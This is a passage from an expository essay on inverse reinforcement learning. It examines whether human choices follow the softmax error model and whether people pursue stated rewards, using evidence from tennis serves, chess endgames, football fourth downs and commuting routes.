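Their result applies when simplicity is the only restriction a researcher places on the planner, and in practice everyone assumes more. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, which rules out the traffic lover. Claim B, that people pursue the reward they are given, can also serve as a normative assumption, but it is much stronger.

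### When the data can refute the model

A log of the driver's morning routes can still be evidence against particular combinations of assumptions. Suppose that over 100 mornings the driver takes the motorway 50 times, Market Street 45 and the river road 5.

| Route | Minutes | Observed | Softmax, free reward | Softmax, −1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Market Street | 11 | 45% | 45% | 32% |
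| River road | 13 | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The softmax rule fits exactly if the researcher can give each route any reward, as with the original log, so the fit is not evidence for the model. With β = 1, the reward must be 0.11 lower for Market Street than for the motorway, and 2.30 lower for the river road than for the motorway.

Now suppose the given reward is −1 per minute, so only β is free. The odds of the motorway against Market Street are 50 to 45 for a difference of one minute, so β = log(50/45), or about 0.1. The odds of the motorway against the river road are 10 to 1 for three minutes, so β = log(10)/3, or about 0.77. Comparing Market Street with the river road gives about 1.10, so no single β fits all three comparisons.

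The average trip takes 10.6 minutes, as in the original log, so maximum likelihood again gives a β of 0.61 and the predictions in the last column. If the model were right, a mismatch this large would occur by chance in about 3 in 1,000 such logs.

The mismatch counts against claims B and C (the softmax rule) both being true, but doesn't show which is wrong. Claim C could be the wrong one, because a driver who wants only to save time, but is happy with any route under 12 minutes and occasionally slips, would produce shares much like these. Claim B could be wrong instead, since a driver who follows the softmax rule with a β of 0.77 and likes Market Street as much as saving 0.86 minutes would produce exactly these shares.

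A researcher can test the model without knowing the whole reward, but must restrict the reward enough that some possible data would not fit. Three shares that add up to 100% provide only two independent numbers. Fitting a reward based on minutes alone uses one of them and leaves the other to test the model. If the researcher adds a weight for turns, the model will usually fit exactly, so the fit no longer tests it.

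Another option is to let each route have any reward but hold those rewards fixed across several tasks. If the city closes the river road, the softmax rule predicts that this driver will take the motorway on 53% of mornings and Market Street on 47%. A long log showing 70% and 30% instead would contradict the model. Varying the task can also help to identify the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that watching a softmax chooser in two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows any planner, because the proofs assume the softmax rule.

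Knowing the planner is not always enough to infer the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers people who discount hyperbolically, like the agent who set off for the vegetarian cafe but stopped at the donut store. Their preferences change along the way, so it is unclear which choice is best for them. The paper proves that, in general, even unlimited observation of such a person does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

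### Mismatches that do no harm

Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of people will be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so the practical question is how much a wrong model matters. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), they suppose that an algorithm with unlimited data assumes one rule for turning rewards into behaviour while the person follows another. They count the inference as successful if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They also use a stricter test, which requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

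They find that a model of perfect choice is very sensitive to such mismatches. Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax rule action by action, is robust to at least moderate ones, and the causal entropy model is between the two.

Fitting the softmax rule can identify the driver's best route even when the driver's errors don't follow that rule. When each route can have any reward, the fit gives the highest reward to the route the driver takes most often, so it is right about the best route if that is the one the driver takes most often. A wrong positive value of β doesn't change which route gets the highest reward, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

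None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what actions do. The example of the player with the two songs showed how a wrong discount factor can distort an inferred preference. Skalse and Abate find the lack of robustness to the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

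These tests are pass or fail, so an inferred reward that leads to a slightly worse route gets the same result as one that leads to the longest route.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They first show that the error can be large. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible value.

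In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers when the reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. They follow the softmax rule, except that when θ is below 0.001 they are a billion times more likely than the rule implies to pick a number in one extremely narrow band. If the band is around 0.9 and the person picks 0.9, a researcher using the softmax model will infer a high θ, although that choice is far more likely when θ is below 0.001. Because the band can be so narrow, the model can be almost right overall and still be wrong about the one choice in the data.

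Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the researcher's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases, and find one called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition, they prove that

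expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between model and person

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The parameter c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. If c is 1 and the average mismatch is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition for this guarantee fails. They also define the true reward as the one that a correct model would infer from the same data, so the formula covers only the error from using the wrong model, not the error from having few observations. Their further bounds, which relate the mismatch to the size of a particular bias, can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for false beliefs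 about what actions do is 800 times the size of the error in those beliefs.

Their experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew with the mismatch between the assumed and simulated behaviour, but without sudden jumps. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and tried to infer the position of the landing pad from the program's play. The inferred position became more accurate as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

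The problem was easier than usual in this last test, because the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to explain. A researcher who adds one bias at a time has no guarantee that each addition brings the model closer to the person. The researchers also assumed claim B by treating the pad's position as the players' true aim.

### Biases that reveal the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer can often learn more about a person's reward if the person is biased than if they are perfectly rational. They simulated people with various biases in 20 small random tasks, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much an observer who knew the bias could learn. Some degree of each type of bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, except for one type based on how people perceive gains and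 losses.

If a rational driver always takes the motorway, we can infer that it is the best route, but not by how much. If the driver instead follows the softmax rule with a known β, we can tell how much worse each slower route is from its share of trips. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks the reward can be fully recovered from softmax choices, even though perfect choices give no information about it.

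Short-sightedness can also help an observer infer the reward. In a driving simulator, a driver who had to merge into traffic was given one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned only three steps ahead, a driver with a strong preference for speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer learned about as much as it would from ruling out two of the four rewards.

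These benefits depend on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed the softmax rule, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. For example, a person who plans only a short way ahead may walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

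Even an imperfect model of the person's bias often let the observer do much better than assuming the softmax rule. This held when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when the observer assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting for a person who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, they would not know real people's true reward and so could not compare it with the inferred one. Asking people what they want would not solve this, because biases may also affect their answers. The comparison may also put the softmax rule at a slight disadvantage, because the observer used a fixed β of 10 and so treated people as quite reliable.

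### Assuming that people are too careful

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that setting β too high usually does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a researcher thinks a driver is equally likely to prefer the motorway or Market Street, by one unit in either case. The driver prefers the motorway but takes Market Street on the first morning. With a β of 0.61, the researcher's belief in the true preference falls from 50% to 35%. With a β of 5, it falls to 0.7%. With a β of 0.1, it falls only to 47.5%, so the researcher learns slowly but isn't misled.

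The probability that a model assigns to a mistake shrinks exponentially as β rises. For a trip on the river road, which takes the driver three minutes longer, the probability is at most exp(−3β), or 5% when β is 1 and about 3 in 10 million when β is 5. With β that high, the researcher will prefer almost any reward under which the trip was not a mistake.

Skalse and Abate's more reassuring result does not contradict this, because it applies to a different setting. They assume unlimited data, and their tests ignore the overall scale of the reward, so a wrong β does not change the ranking of the driver's routes. A researcher with a few observations and a fixed list of candidate rewards cannot rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β, and a β that is too high leads them to draw firm conclusions from a few early mistakes.

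The paper also reports a small study of seven people, who gave demonstrations and compared pairs of paths in a grid world under five different rewards. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. For each reward, they estimated β from the other four. With demonstrations, using this estimate instead of a default β of 1 made the inferred rewards more accurate. It made little difference with comparisons, which people found easy. It helped most when the software could choose which kind of question to ask.

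Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The study also assumed that people optimise the reward they are given (claim B), both when estimating β and when scoring the inferred rewards. The researchers acknowledge this assumption, which they describe as being able to "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

### Doing without the softmax rule

Recent work also tries to avoid assuming a particular pattern of errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the researcher only has to state how far each person might fall short of the best possible reward. The method then keeps every reward consistent with these limits.

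Suppose a researcher sets the penalty for each minute at 1 unit and wants to know how much the driver with the 50/45/5 log likes the river road. If the driver falls at most 0.7 units short of the best on average, the extra value of the river road could be anything from −2 to about 3.3. The driver could therefore mildly like or dislike the river, but could not strongly like it. The driver also could not be the traffic lover, who would fall 2.4 units short.

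Adding demonstrators who share the same true reward can only narrow the range of possible rewards. The paper proves that with enough varied demonstrators, the method can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. It also constructs cases where the method is almost exact but a maximum-entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount. One reason is that the maximum-entropy model tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

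The method still needs an assumption about the planner, because the stated limits must be true. If the driver falls 1 unit short and the researcher states a limit of 0.7, the method may discard the true reward. A limit that is too loose leaves a wide range of possible rewards. A reward that is the same for everything satisfies any limit, so the researcher needs a further rule to exclude it.

Villin and colleagues still use the softmax rule but assume that the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective. The demonstrator follows the rule for a reward close to the intended one, and this nearby reward stays the same in every environment. They then measure how well a policy based on the inferred reward performs under the intended reward. Part of the policy's shortfall shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest is at most proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall, and more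 demonstrations do not remove it.

The same result applies when β is wrong. The potential damage then grows with the square of the error, so a 30% error can do nine times as much damage as a 10% error. A wrong β matters here because Villin and colleagues score policies that remain partly random, and the size of the rewards determines how random they are.

For claim B, this means that a small departure from the given reward need not ruin the inference. If a driver likes the river only slightly, assuming that the driver cares only about time will make the inference only a little worse. The proof requires the pursued reward to be close to the given one, so it doesn't cover a driver who takes the river road mainly for the view.

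## Do people optimise the score in games?

Researchers often assume claim B, that people pursue the reward they are given, when they study games, where that reward is the score. For example, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) treated the scores of nine Atari games as "true" reward functions and used them to simulate most of the human judgements in their experiments. In one game, Enduro, every program they trained outscored their human expert. The expert may have lacked skill or cared about something besides points, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

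### Why games favour the assumption

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but agrees to hit it there with a club. On this account, anyone who is really playing has accepted the goal and the rules, which makes claim B almost true by definition. Suits called someone who follows the rules but ignores the goal a trifler. Triflers look as though they are playing, but they aren't. For example, a chess player might make legal moves only to form a pretty pattern, and a researcher who assumed this person wanted to win would count many of those moves as errors.

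In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen adds that people often adopt the goal of winning only temporarily, because they enjoy the struggle. Such a player may try as hard as possible to win a board game against a friend, yet refuse to read a strategy guide because it would make their games one-sided and dull. Claim B can then be true of the player's moves but false of their preparation, choice of opponent and decision about when to stop.

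Games have several features that make claim B more plausible, but any of them can be missing.

| Feature | Why it helps | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is stated | The researcher doesn't have to guess it | Minecraft, a building game that people can enjoy without any set task |
| Players accept the goal | They make it their own while they play | A parent who lets a child win |
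| The rules are closed | Nothing outside the game changes what a move is worth | A tennis player saving energy for tomorrow's match |
| Feedback is quick | Players soon discover their mistakes | A football coach whose gamble affects a result an hour later |
| Outside consequences are small | Players have little reason to pursue anything else | A coach who could lose their job |

Players who meet all of these conditions are hard to find. Professionals have practised for years and play for a lot of money, so they have good reason to win, but they also have careers and reputations to protect. Casual players have less at stake outside the game, but also less reason to care about the score.

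### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Economists have tested whether professional athletes play the strategies that are optimal in game theory. A tennis server who always aims at the same side becomes predictable, so a good server has to vary the side. Suppose aiming left wins the server 50% of points if the receiver expects left and 80% if the receiver expects right. Aiming right wins 70% if the receiver expects left and 60% if the receiver expects right.

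If the receiver expects each side half the time, the server wins 65% of points in either direction. If the server aims left on a quarter of serves, the receiver does equally well whichever side they expect. When both do this, neither player can gain by changing strategy, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts that a server's win rate will be the same in every direction.

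Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, tested this prediction on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 professional matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. Their test includes a random element, so they ran it many times. For men's first serves, it never rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. For women, it rejected them in about 45% of runs for first serves and 16% for second serves. Women's play against higher-ranked receivers fitted the theory, but their play against lower-ranked receivers clearly did not. The same test always rejected equal win rates in an older laboratory experiment in which students made 5,250 choices.

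Penalty kicks in football give similar results from much less data. Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals play minimax* (2003) found that kickers scored about equally often in each direction and that their earlier choices did not predict their later ones. It covered 1,417 penalties and rejected equal scoring rates for only two of the 22 kickers tested. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had found that play in 459 penalties matched the theory's broad predictions. But a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, and Gauriot and colleagues point out that Palacios-Huerta's analysis ignored this. The result may also depend on how finely a researcher divides the goal. A student paper, Sentana Lledo's *The Behaviour of Players in Games with a Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (2015), found equal scoring rates for left and right but not with more options.

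These results are good evidence for claim B, mostly about the receiver. A receiver who left one side open would let the server win more points there, so equal win rates suggest that receivers are trying hard to win points and know how. The results are weaker evidence about the server. When every direction wins equally often, a server who simply liked aiming left would lose no points by doing so until the receiver noticed. Gauriot and colleagues found that servers of both sexes were somewhat predictable from one serve to the next, and that higher-ranked men were less so.

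### Why the softmax rule needs changing when there is an opponent

The server in the example should aim left on 25% of serves, even though both directions win 65% of points. The ordinary softmax rule gives equally good options equal probabilities, so it predicts 50%. If the server did aim left half the time, the receiver could always expect left and cut the server's win rate to 60%.

The server in the example wants only to win, but a researcher who treated the receiver as a fixed part of the environment would mistake the server's skill for a preference for aiming right. Because the odds of right against left are 3 to 1, the researcher would infer that the server places an extra value of log(3)/β on aiming right. If β is 10 and winning a point is worth 1, this bonus is worth as much as an 11-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning the point.

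*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) adapted the maximum-entropy model to avoid this mistake. It replaced the person's reward with regret, which is how much a player could expect to gain by systematically changing their choices, such as aiming right whenever they would have aimed left. The method predicts the most spread-out behaviour in which players have no more regret than in the recorded games, whatever weights they put on the listed features of the outcome. The server in the example has no regret about direction, so the method can explain the serves without assuming that the server prefers to aim right.

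Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had proposed another solution in 1995, in which both players follow the softmax rule and respond to each other's actual mix of choices. The two options' win rates must then differ slightly to produce a 25/75 split, and the difference shrinks as β grows. Under either solution, a researcher can't measure β from a competitive game by using the single-person formula and ignoring the opponent.

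### Tests that find mistakes at the top

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), however, found that professional servers could have raised their chance of winning the service game in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface with enough data to analyse. The analysis added serves aimed at the receiver's body and let play depend on the score and on the previous two first serves.

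Small mistakes on single points add up because a player must win at least four points to win a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. By the paper's estimates, the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%.

These large gains may be overstated. The calculation assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt, but Anderson and colleagues expect that receivers eventually would. A strategy chosen because it looks best in a limited sample also tends to look better than it is. The researchers checked for this by varying their estimates at random, but the variations centred on the same estimates, so some of the exaggeration may remain. They say the ultimate test would be a field experiment.

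The paper's attempt to explain the mistakes is more useful. It assumes that servers want to win and compares three models of that aim, in which servers look ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the game. Each model includes softmax random errors, but the fitted errors were very small. The models could match the serves only if players had wrong beliefs about how often each kind of serve succeeds. If players did have such beliefs, they satisfy claim B, but random error explains little of their play, as the researchers who blame false beliefs would expect.

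None of the three versions includes energy saved for later games, so any such saving would have to be modelled as a false belief. Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026), in *Rules create unequal rewards*, argue that saving energy is an important part of playing well. Points won in a lost game don't count towards the match, so a player can win more points and still lose, as Roger Federer did against Djokovic in the 2019 Wimbledon final, by 218 points to 204. A player who is 0–3 down in a game might therefore benefit from easing off.

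Yoshizawa and colleagues analysed 226,795 games by 178 players. For each player, they calculated the best possible trade-off between winning games and playing few points, given the player's average success on a point. Two women in their data each won 39% of points when receiving, but one won 30% of her receiving games and the other 22%, because the first won more of her points when level or ahead.

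Players who won over 70% of their Grand Slam matches usually came closer to the best trade-off than players who won fewer than half. If we picked one player at random from each group, the more successful one would be more efficient in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on sex and who was serving. This supports claim B if the reward is winning matches. A researcher who instead assumed a reward of one unit per point won would count easing off at 0–3 as an error. But the study did not observe effort directly. Players are also 0–3 down more often against strong opponents, which would lower their success at that score even if they never eased off.

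The importance of a point may also affect where players serve. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015. Their win rates looked equal across directions until the researchers separated the high-pressure points, such as those where the server was one point from losing the game. The players used their best serves more often on those points. This makes them easier to predict, but the researchers acknowledge that the strategy could still be sensible if a serve works less well the more often the opponent sees it.

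Even professionals sometimes seem to want something besides winning. Time magazine describes a study in which higher-ranked men were more likely to make embarrassing challenges to line calls. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, pride and shame. Pride would be an aim that the score leaves out, but overconfidence would be a false belief, which a player who only wants to win could also hold.

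### Playing for novelty, learning and power

People who play for fun have more freedom to ignore the score. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared recordings of people playing three Atari games and Minecraft with up to seven computer agents in each game, for a total of 26 agent-game pairings. Some agents pursued the score, some looked for situations they could not predict, some did both, one acted at random and one did nothing.

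For each pairing, the researchers measured the agent's score, its similarity to human play and the variety of what it saw on the screen. Similarity to human play correlated more strongly with variety (0.89) than with the score (0.67). They concluded that exploration may capture more of human behaviour than the score does.

The researchers measured similarity crudely. They shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey, then listed the distinct images the agent had seen and those people had seen. Similarity was the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. This ignored which buttons the player pressed, the order of events and how often each image appeared. Even in Breakout, the simplest game, the most human-like agent scored only 3.5%. An agent that sees more of the game also has more chances to see something a person saw, which could explain part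 of the correlation between similarity and variety.

When the researchers used another measure, which compares the two distributions of images, the correlations fell to 0.26 for the score and 0.77 for variety. The gap remained, but its size depended on the measure. In Minecraft alone, similarity correlated slightly more with the score than with variety, but with only five agents this could be chance.

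A further difficulty in using these results against claim B is that a person may want a high score but lack the skill to get one, and so play differently from a program that scores well. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent most like people also scored highest. It pursued both the score and novelty, and people might want both too. Matusch and colleagues also don't know what instructions the players received, so some may have had no reason to treat the score as their goal.

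In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) studied what people enjoy in games, using players' ratings of more than 260,000 levels in a puzzle game, a racing game and Super Mario Maker. In all three, players tended to prefer levels of intermediate difficulty, where they probably learn the most. In Super Mario Maker, players also liked very easy levels and levels about as hard as they expected.

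The researchers then ran two experiments in which participants received a fixed payment regardless of performance. In one, 98 people guessed numbers from a series of machines and could move on whenever they liked. They stayed longest with machines whose numbers varied a little. In the other, 44 people uncovered squares on a grid, and they opened more squares on grids with higher points, although nobody had told them to collect points.

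The grid experiment suggests that people like points for their own sake, which supports claim B a little. The other results concern which games people choose and how long they play, so they fit Nguyen's account of players who try to win but choose their games for the struggle. Someone can prefer a hard level and still try to finish it as well as possible. Including the choice of level, or the decision to stop, in the demonstration would be a mistake, because a model that assumed the player wanted only to complete levels would treat leaving an easy level for a hard one as an error.

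Some players may also want to expand what they can do next, which researchers call empowerment. Brändle led a 2023 study of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which people start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players preferred to make objects that looked useful for making further objects, rather than just trying the combinations most likely to work. This preference disappeared in a version that gave the objects meaningless names and pictures.

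This is weaker evidence against claim B than it may seem. If the given reward is the total number of objects discovered, making a useful object early is a good way to increase it, so a player who plans ahead would do so. The researcher therefore cannot tell a preference for empowerment from careful planning unless the two lead to different moves. The researcher could test this by offering players a useful object just before the game ends, when it can no longer help them discover anything.

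### Chess, where the best move is known

Testing claim C, that errors follow the softmax rule, requires knowing how much each error worsens the result. This is possible in chess endgames, because computers have worked out the result of every position with few pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used these results to look for blunders in millions of games by amateurs and grandmasters. A blunder is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

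In the study, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's skill or the time left. A simple measure of difficulty, the share of legal moves that are blunders, was a better predictor than the player's rating.

This is consistent with the softmax rule, which predicts more errors when more of the legal moves are blunders. Suppose all blunders are equally bad, and a player is 20 times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular blunder. With ten legal moves, the player blunders 1.2% of the time if two of them are blunders, 4.8% if five are and 31% if nine are. The three researchers found that a formula of this kind roughly matched the average blunder rates.

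The formula fits individual positions less well. It predicts the same blunder rate for any two positions with the same number of good and bad moves and the same loss from an error. Yet the player who overlooks long backward bishop moves will blunder more often when the only good move is one of those than when it is an obvious capture. The researchers also found positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The softmax rule cannot produce this result if skill means a higher β, because raising β makes blunders rarer in every position. Something about those positions must mislead players who know more about chess.

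So how often people make an error does not depend only on how much it worsens their result. A researcher could keep the softmax form by giving each position its own β, as Lerner did for states in other tasks. They would then need to predict β from the position itself, because a β fitted afterwards to each position can match any blunder rate below that of random play.

Perfect play is also not quite the right standard for a game between people, because a player in a drawn position may prefer a move that sets a difficult trap, even if a perfect opponent could punish it. The computer classes such a move as a blunder, although it may increase the chance of beating a human opponent. Errors that throw away a won endgame are harder to explain this way, so they are the best evidence that the player planned badly.

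Models trained to imitate human moves also suggest that different players make many of the same errors. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced one such model, Maia, in 2020 and trained separate versions on games by players of different strengths. At its best, Maia predicted slightly more than half of people's moves, while weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, matched about 40% at most. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the strength it had learned from, which suggests that players of similar strength share many habits. These results do not directly test the softmax rule, because predicting a single move gives little information about how often people choose the others.

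Expert players can share the same mistakes for generations. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* how the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game with a move that players had learned from childhood not to make. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard opening patterns in the corners of the board, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Go masters surely wanted to win, and they had thousands of years of play to learn from. Some of their mistakes came from shared beliefs about what a good move looks like, and independent random errors would not produce such shared mistakes.

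### Fourth down in American football

A team in American football has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies. On fourth down, teams usually kick instead of trying for the remaining yards. They can punt, which pushes the opponents back, or try to kick a field goal, worth three points.

In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), David Romer used records from three National Football League seasons to estimate the value of kicking and of going for the yards on fourth down. He looked at decisions in the first quarter, when the score and the clock matter less and a team that wants to win should try to outscore its opponents. Teams kicked on about nine in ten of the fourth downs where going for the yards looked better.

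As with rejected ultimatum offers, softmax noise alone can't explain this if coaches want to win and know the odds, because they would still choose the best of three options at least a third of the time. Either the coaches had another aim or false beliefs, or Romer's estimates were wrong.

A coach's team might have a 0.50 chance of winning the game if it punts, 0.58 if it goes for the yards and succeeds, and 0.46 if it tries and fails. If the attempt succeeds 60% of the time, going for it gives the team a 0.532 chance of winning, which is better than punting. A record of punts could come from a coach who wrongly thought the attempt would succeed less than a third of the time, or from one who knew the odds but thought the blame for a failed attempt was as bad as losing more than 8 percentage points of win probability.

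Nathan Sandholtz and colleagues treated this as an inverse problem in a study of the 2014 to 2022 seasons. They assumed that coaches choose well but may care more about bad outcomes than they would if they were only maximising the chance of winning. The coaches' decisions were consistent with caution, especially in their team's own half of the field, and they became less cautious over the period. But the researchers also assumed that coaches know the odds, so a coach who underestimated the chance of success would look cautious too.

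Other statisticians, including Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner, doubt that the best choice is always clear. They argue that estimates of win probability are much less certain than they look. All the plays in a game share one final result, so a large collection of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be decisions too close to call. This uncertainty weakens the case against coaches when the estimated difference between the options is small, but it is unlikely to explain why they all tended towards the same choice for so long.

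The trend towards bolder decisions is consistent with coaches having held false beliefs, because they now have better statistical advice that could have corrected them. But the same advice has reached fans and team owners, so a coach may now get less blame for a failed attempt and more for a timid punt. Testing which explanation is right would require changing what coaches know without changing how others judge them.

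### Which players and games support which claim

The evidence for Claim B is strongest for top professionals in contests with a clear winner and quick feedback, such as tennis and penalty kicks. Even there, the researcher has to choose the reward carefully, since a player trying to win the match may give up a point. The evidence is weaker for fourth-down decisions, where the coach can lose their job over a decision that was good for the team, and for people playing video games for fun, who may be exploring, learning or passing the time.

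The evidence for Claim C is weaker. The softmax rule roughly describes average blunder rates in chess endgames, but it misses errors that depend on what players find hard to see. In tennis, random error explained little once the model allowed for wrong beliefs. Researchers who use a game to learn about the planner should therefore expect systematic mistakes, even from players who only want to win.

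The players who best satisfy claim B are also poorly suited to calibrating a model of ordinary people, because years of practice have removed many of the errors the researcher wants to study. Amateurs playing rated chess may be a better compromise, since they usually care about the result, make plenty of mistakes and reach endgames where the best move is known. Small video games like Lunar Lander are convenient, but the researcher needs separate evidence that players care about the score, and paying them for points may not make them care.

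## Do people optimise a stated reward in real tasks?

Outside games there is usually no score, so the researcher has to choose a reward. This is often travel time for commuters or earnings for taxi drivers, and it might be patient survival for doctors. These are sensible guesses, but the features that make claim B plausible in games are weaker or missing in these tasks.

| What helps in games | Commuting | Driving a taxi | Treating a patient |
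|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is stated | Nobody tells drivers to minimise minutes | Fares are explicit, but many drivers choose their own hours | Doctors balance survival, side effects and the patient's wishes |
| Players accept the goal | Some prefer an easy or pleasant road | Some may stop once they have enough for the day | Doctors may disagree about what matters most |
| The rules are closed | A child may need a lift | A long shift today makes tomorrow's harder | Another patient may need the same bed |
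| Feedback is quick | Drivers don't see how long the other route would have taken | Learning where passengers wait can take months | Doctors don't see what the other treatment would have done |
| Outside consequences are small | Arriving late may cost someone their job | The rent may be due | A mistake may end in court |

Drivers and doctors usually know things that the researcher's data leave out, a problem that rarely arises in chess, where the record shows the whole board. When a driver or doctor departs from the given reward, they may want something else, have planned badly, or be acting sensibly on facts that nobody recorded.

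### Do commuters take the fastest route?

Transport planners often assume that drivers take the fastest available route, a principle that John Wardrop set out in 1952. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tested this on 143 people around Minneapolis and St Paul. They put GPS recorders in the participants' cars for up to 13 weeks and used the same cars to estimate traffic speeds on each road at different times of day. They identified 25,157 trips, including 6,059 commutes.

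34% of all trips and 13.5% of commutes followed the fastest route exactly. Allowing up to a tenth of the route to differ raised these shares to about 40% and 21.7%. Many short trips have only one sensible route, which explains part of the gap between commutes and other trips.

Most drivers lost little time. About half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. But five minutes is a fifth of the average commute in the area, and about 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than the fastest route.

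The low rate of exact matches is weak evidence against claim B, because a city has many routes that are almost equally fast. Suppose a driver has one fastest route and ten others that each take 30 seconds longer. A driver who cares only about time, and follows the softmax rule with a β of 1 per minute, takes the fastest route on 14% of mornings and loses an average of 26 seconds per trip.

Long detours are stronger evidence, but they are also the most likely to have a hidden explanation. Zhu and Levinson counted a trip as finished when the driver turned off the engine or the car stayed put for five minutes. A parent who took two minutes to drop a child at school would therefore seem to have chosen a needlessly slow route to work. The researchers acknowledge they could not exclude such cases. They had also recruited people whose commutes were likely to change when a rebuilt bridge opened,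 about three weeks into the recording, so some drivers may still have been trying out new routes.

Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, found similar rates among taxis carrying passengers in Shenzhen, China. On one weekday, 28% of routes matched the fastest route exactly and 38% matched it within a 10% margin. Yet a model in which everyone minimises their own travel time predicted the total traffic at each junction fairly well. Drivers' deviations from the fastest route can partly cancel out, so a model may predict total traffic well while being wrong about most drivers.

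### Habits and costs nobody listed

Following the same drivers for longer shows whether they repeat their deviations from the fastest route. *Understanding individual routing behaviour* (Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2016) analysed 92,419 trips by 526 private cars in four European cities over 18 months. It grouped the trips by start and end point to see how each driver's route varied. On about a third of these routine journeys, the driver used only one route. Where drivers used several, one usually dominated, especially once they had made the journey more than 20 times.

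In about 53% of cases, the driver's favourite route was not the top suggestion of a popular online navigation service. The service offered up to three suggestions, and in about 34% of cases none of them matched any route the driver ever used.

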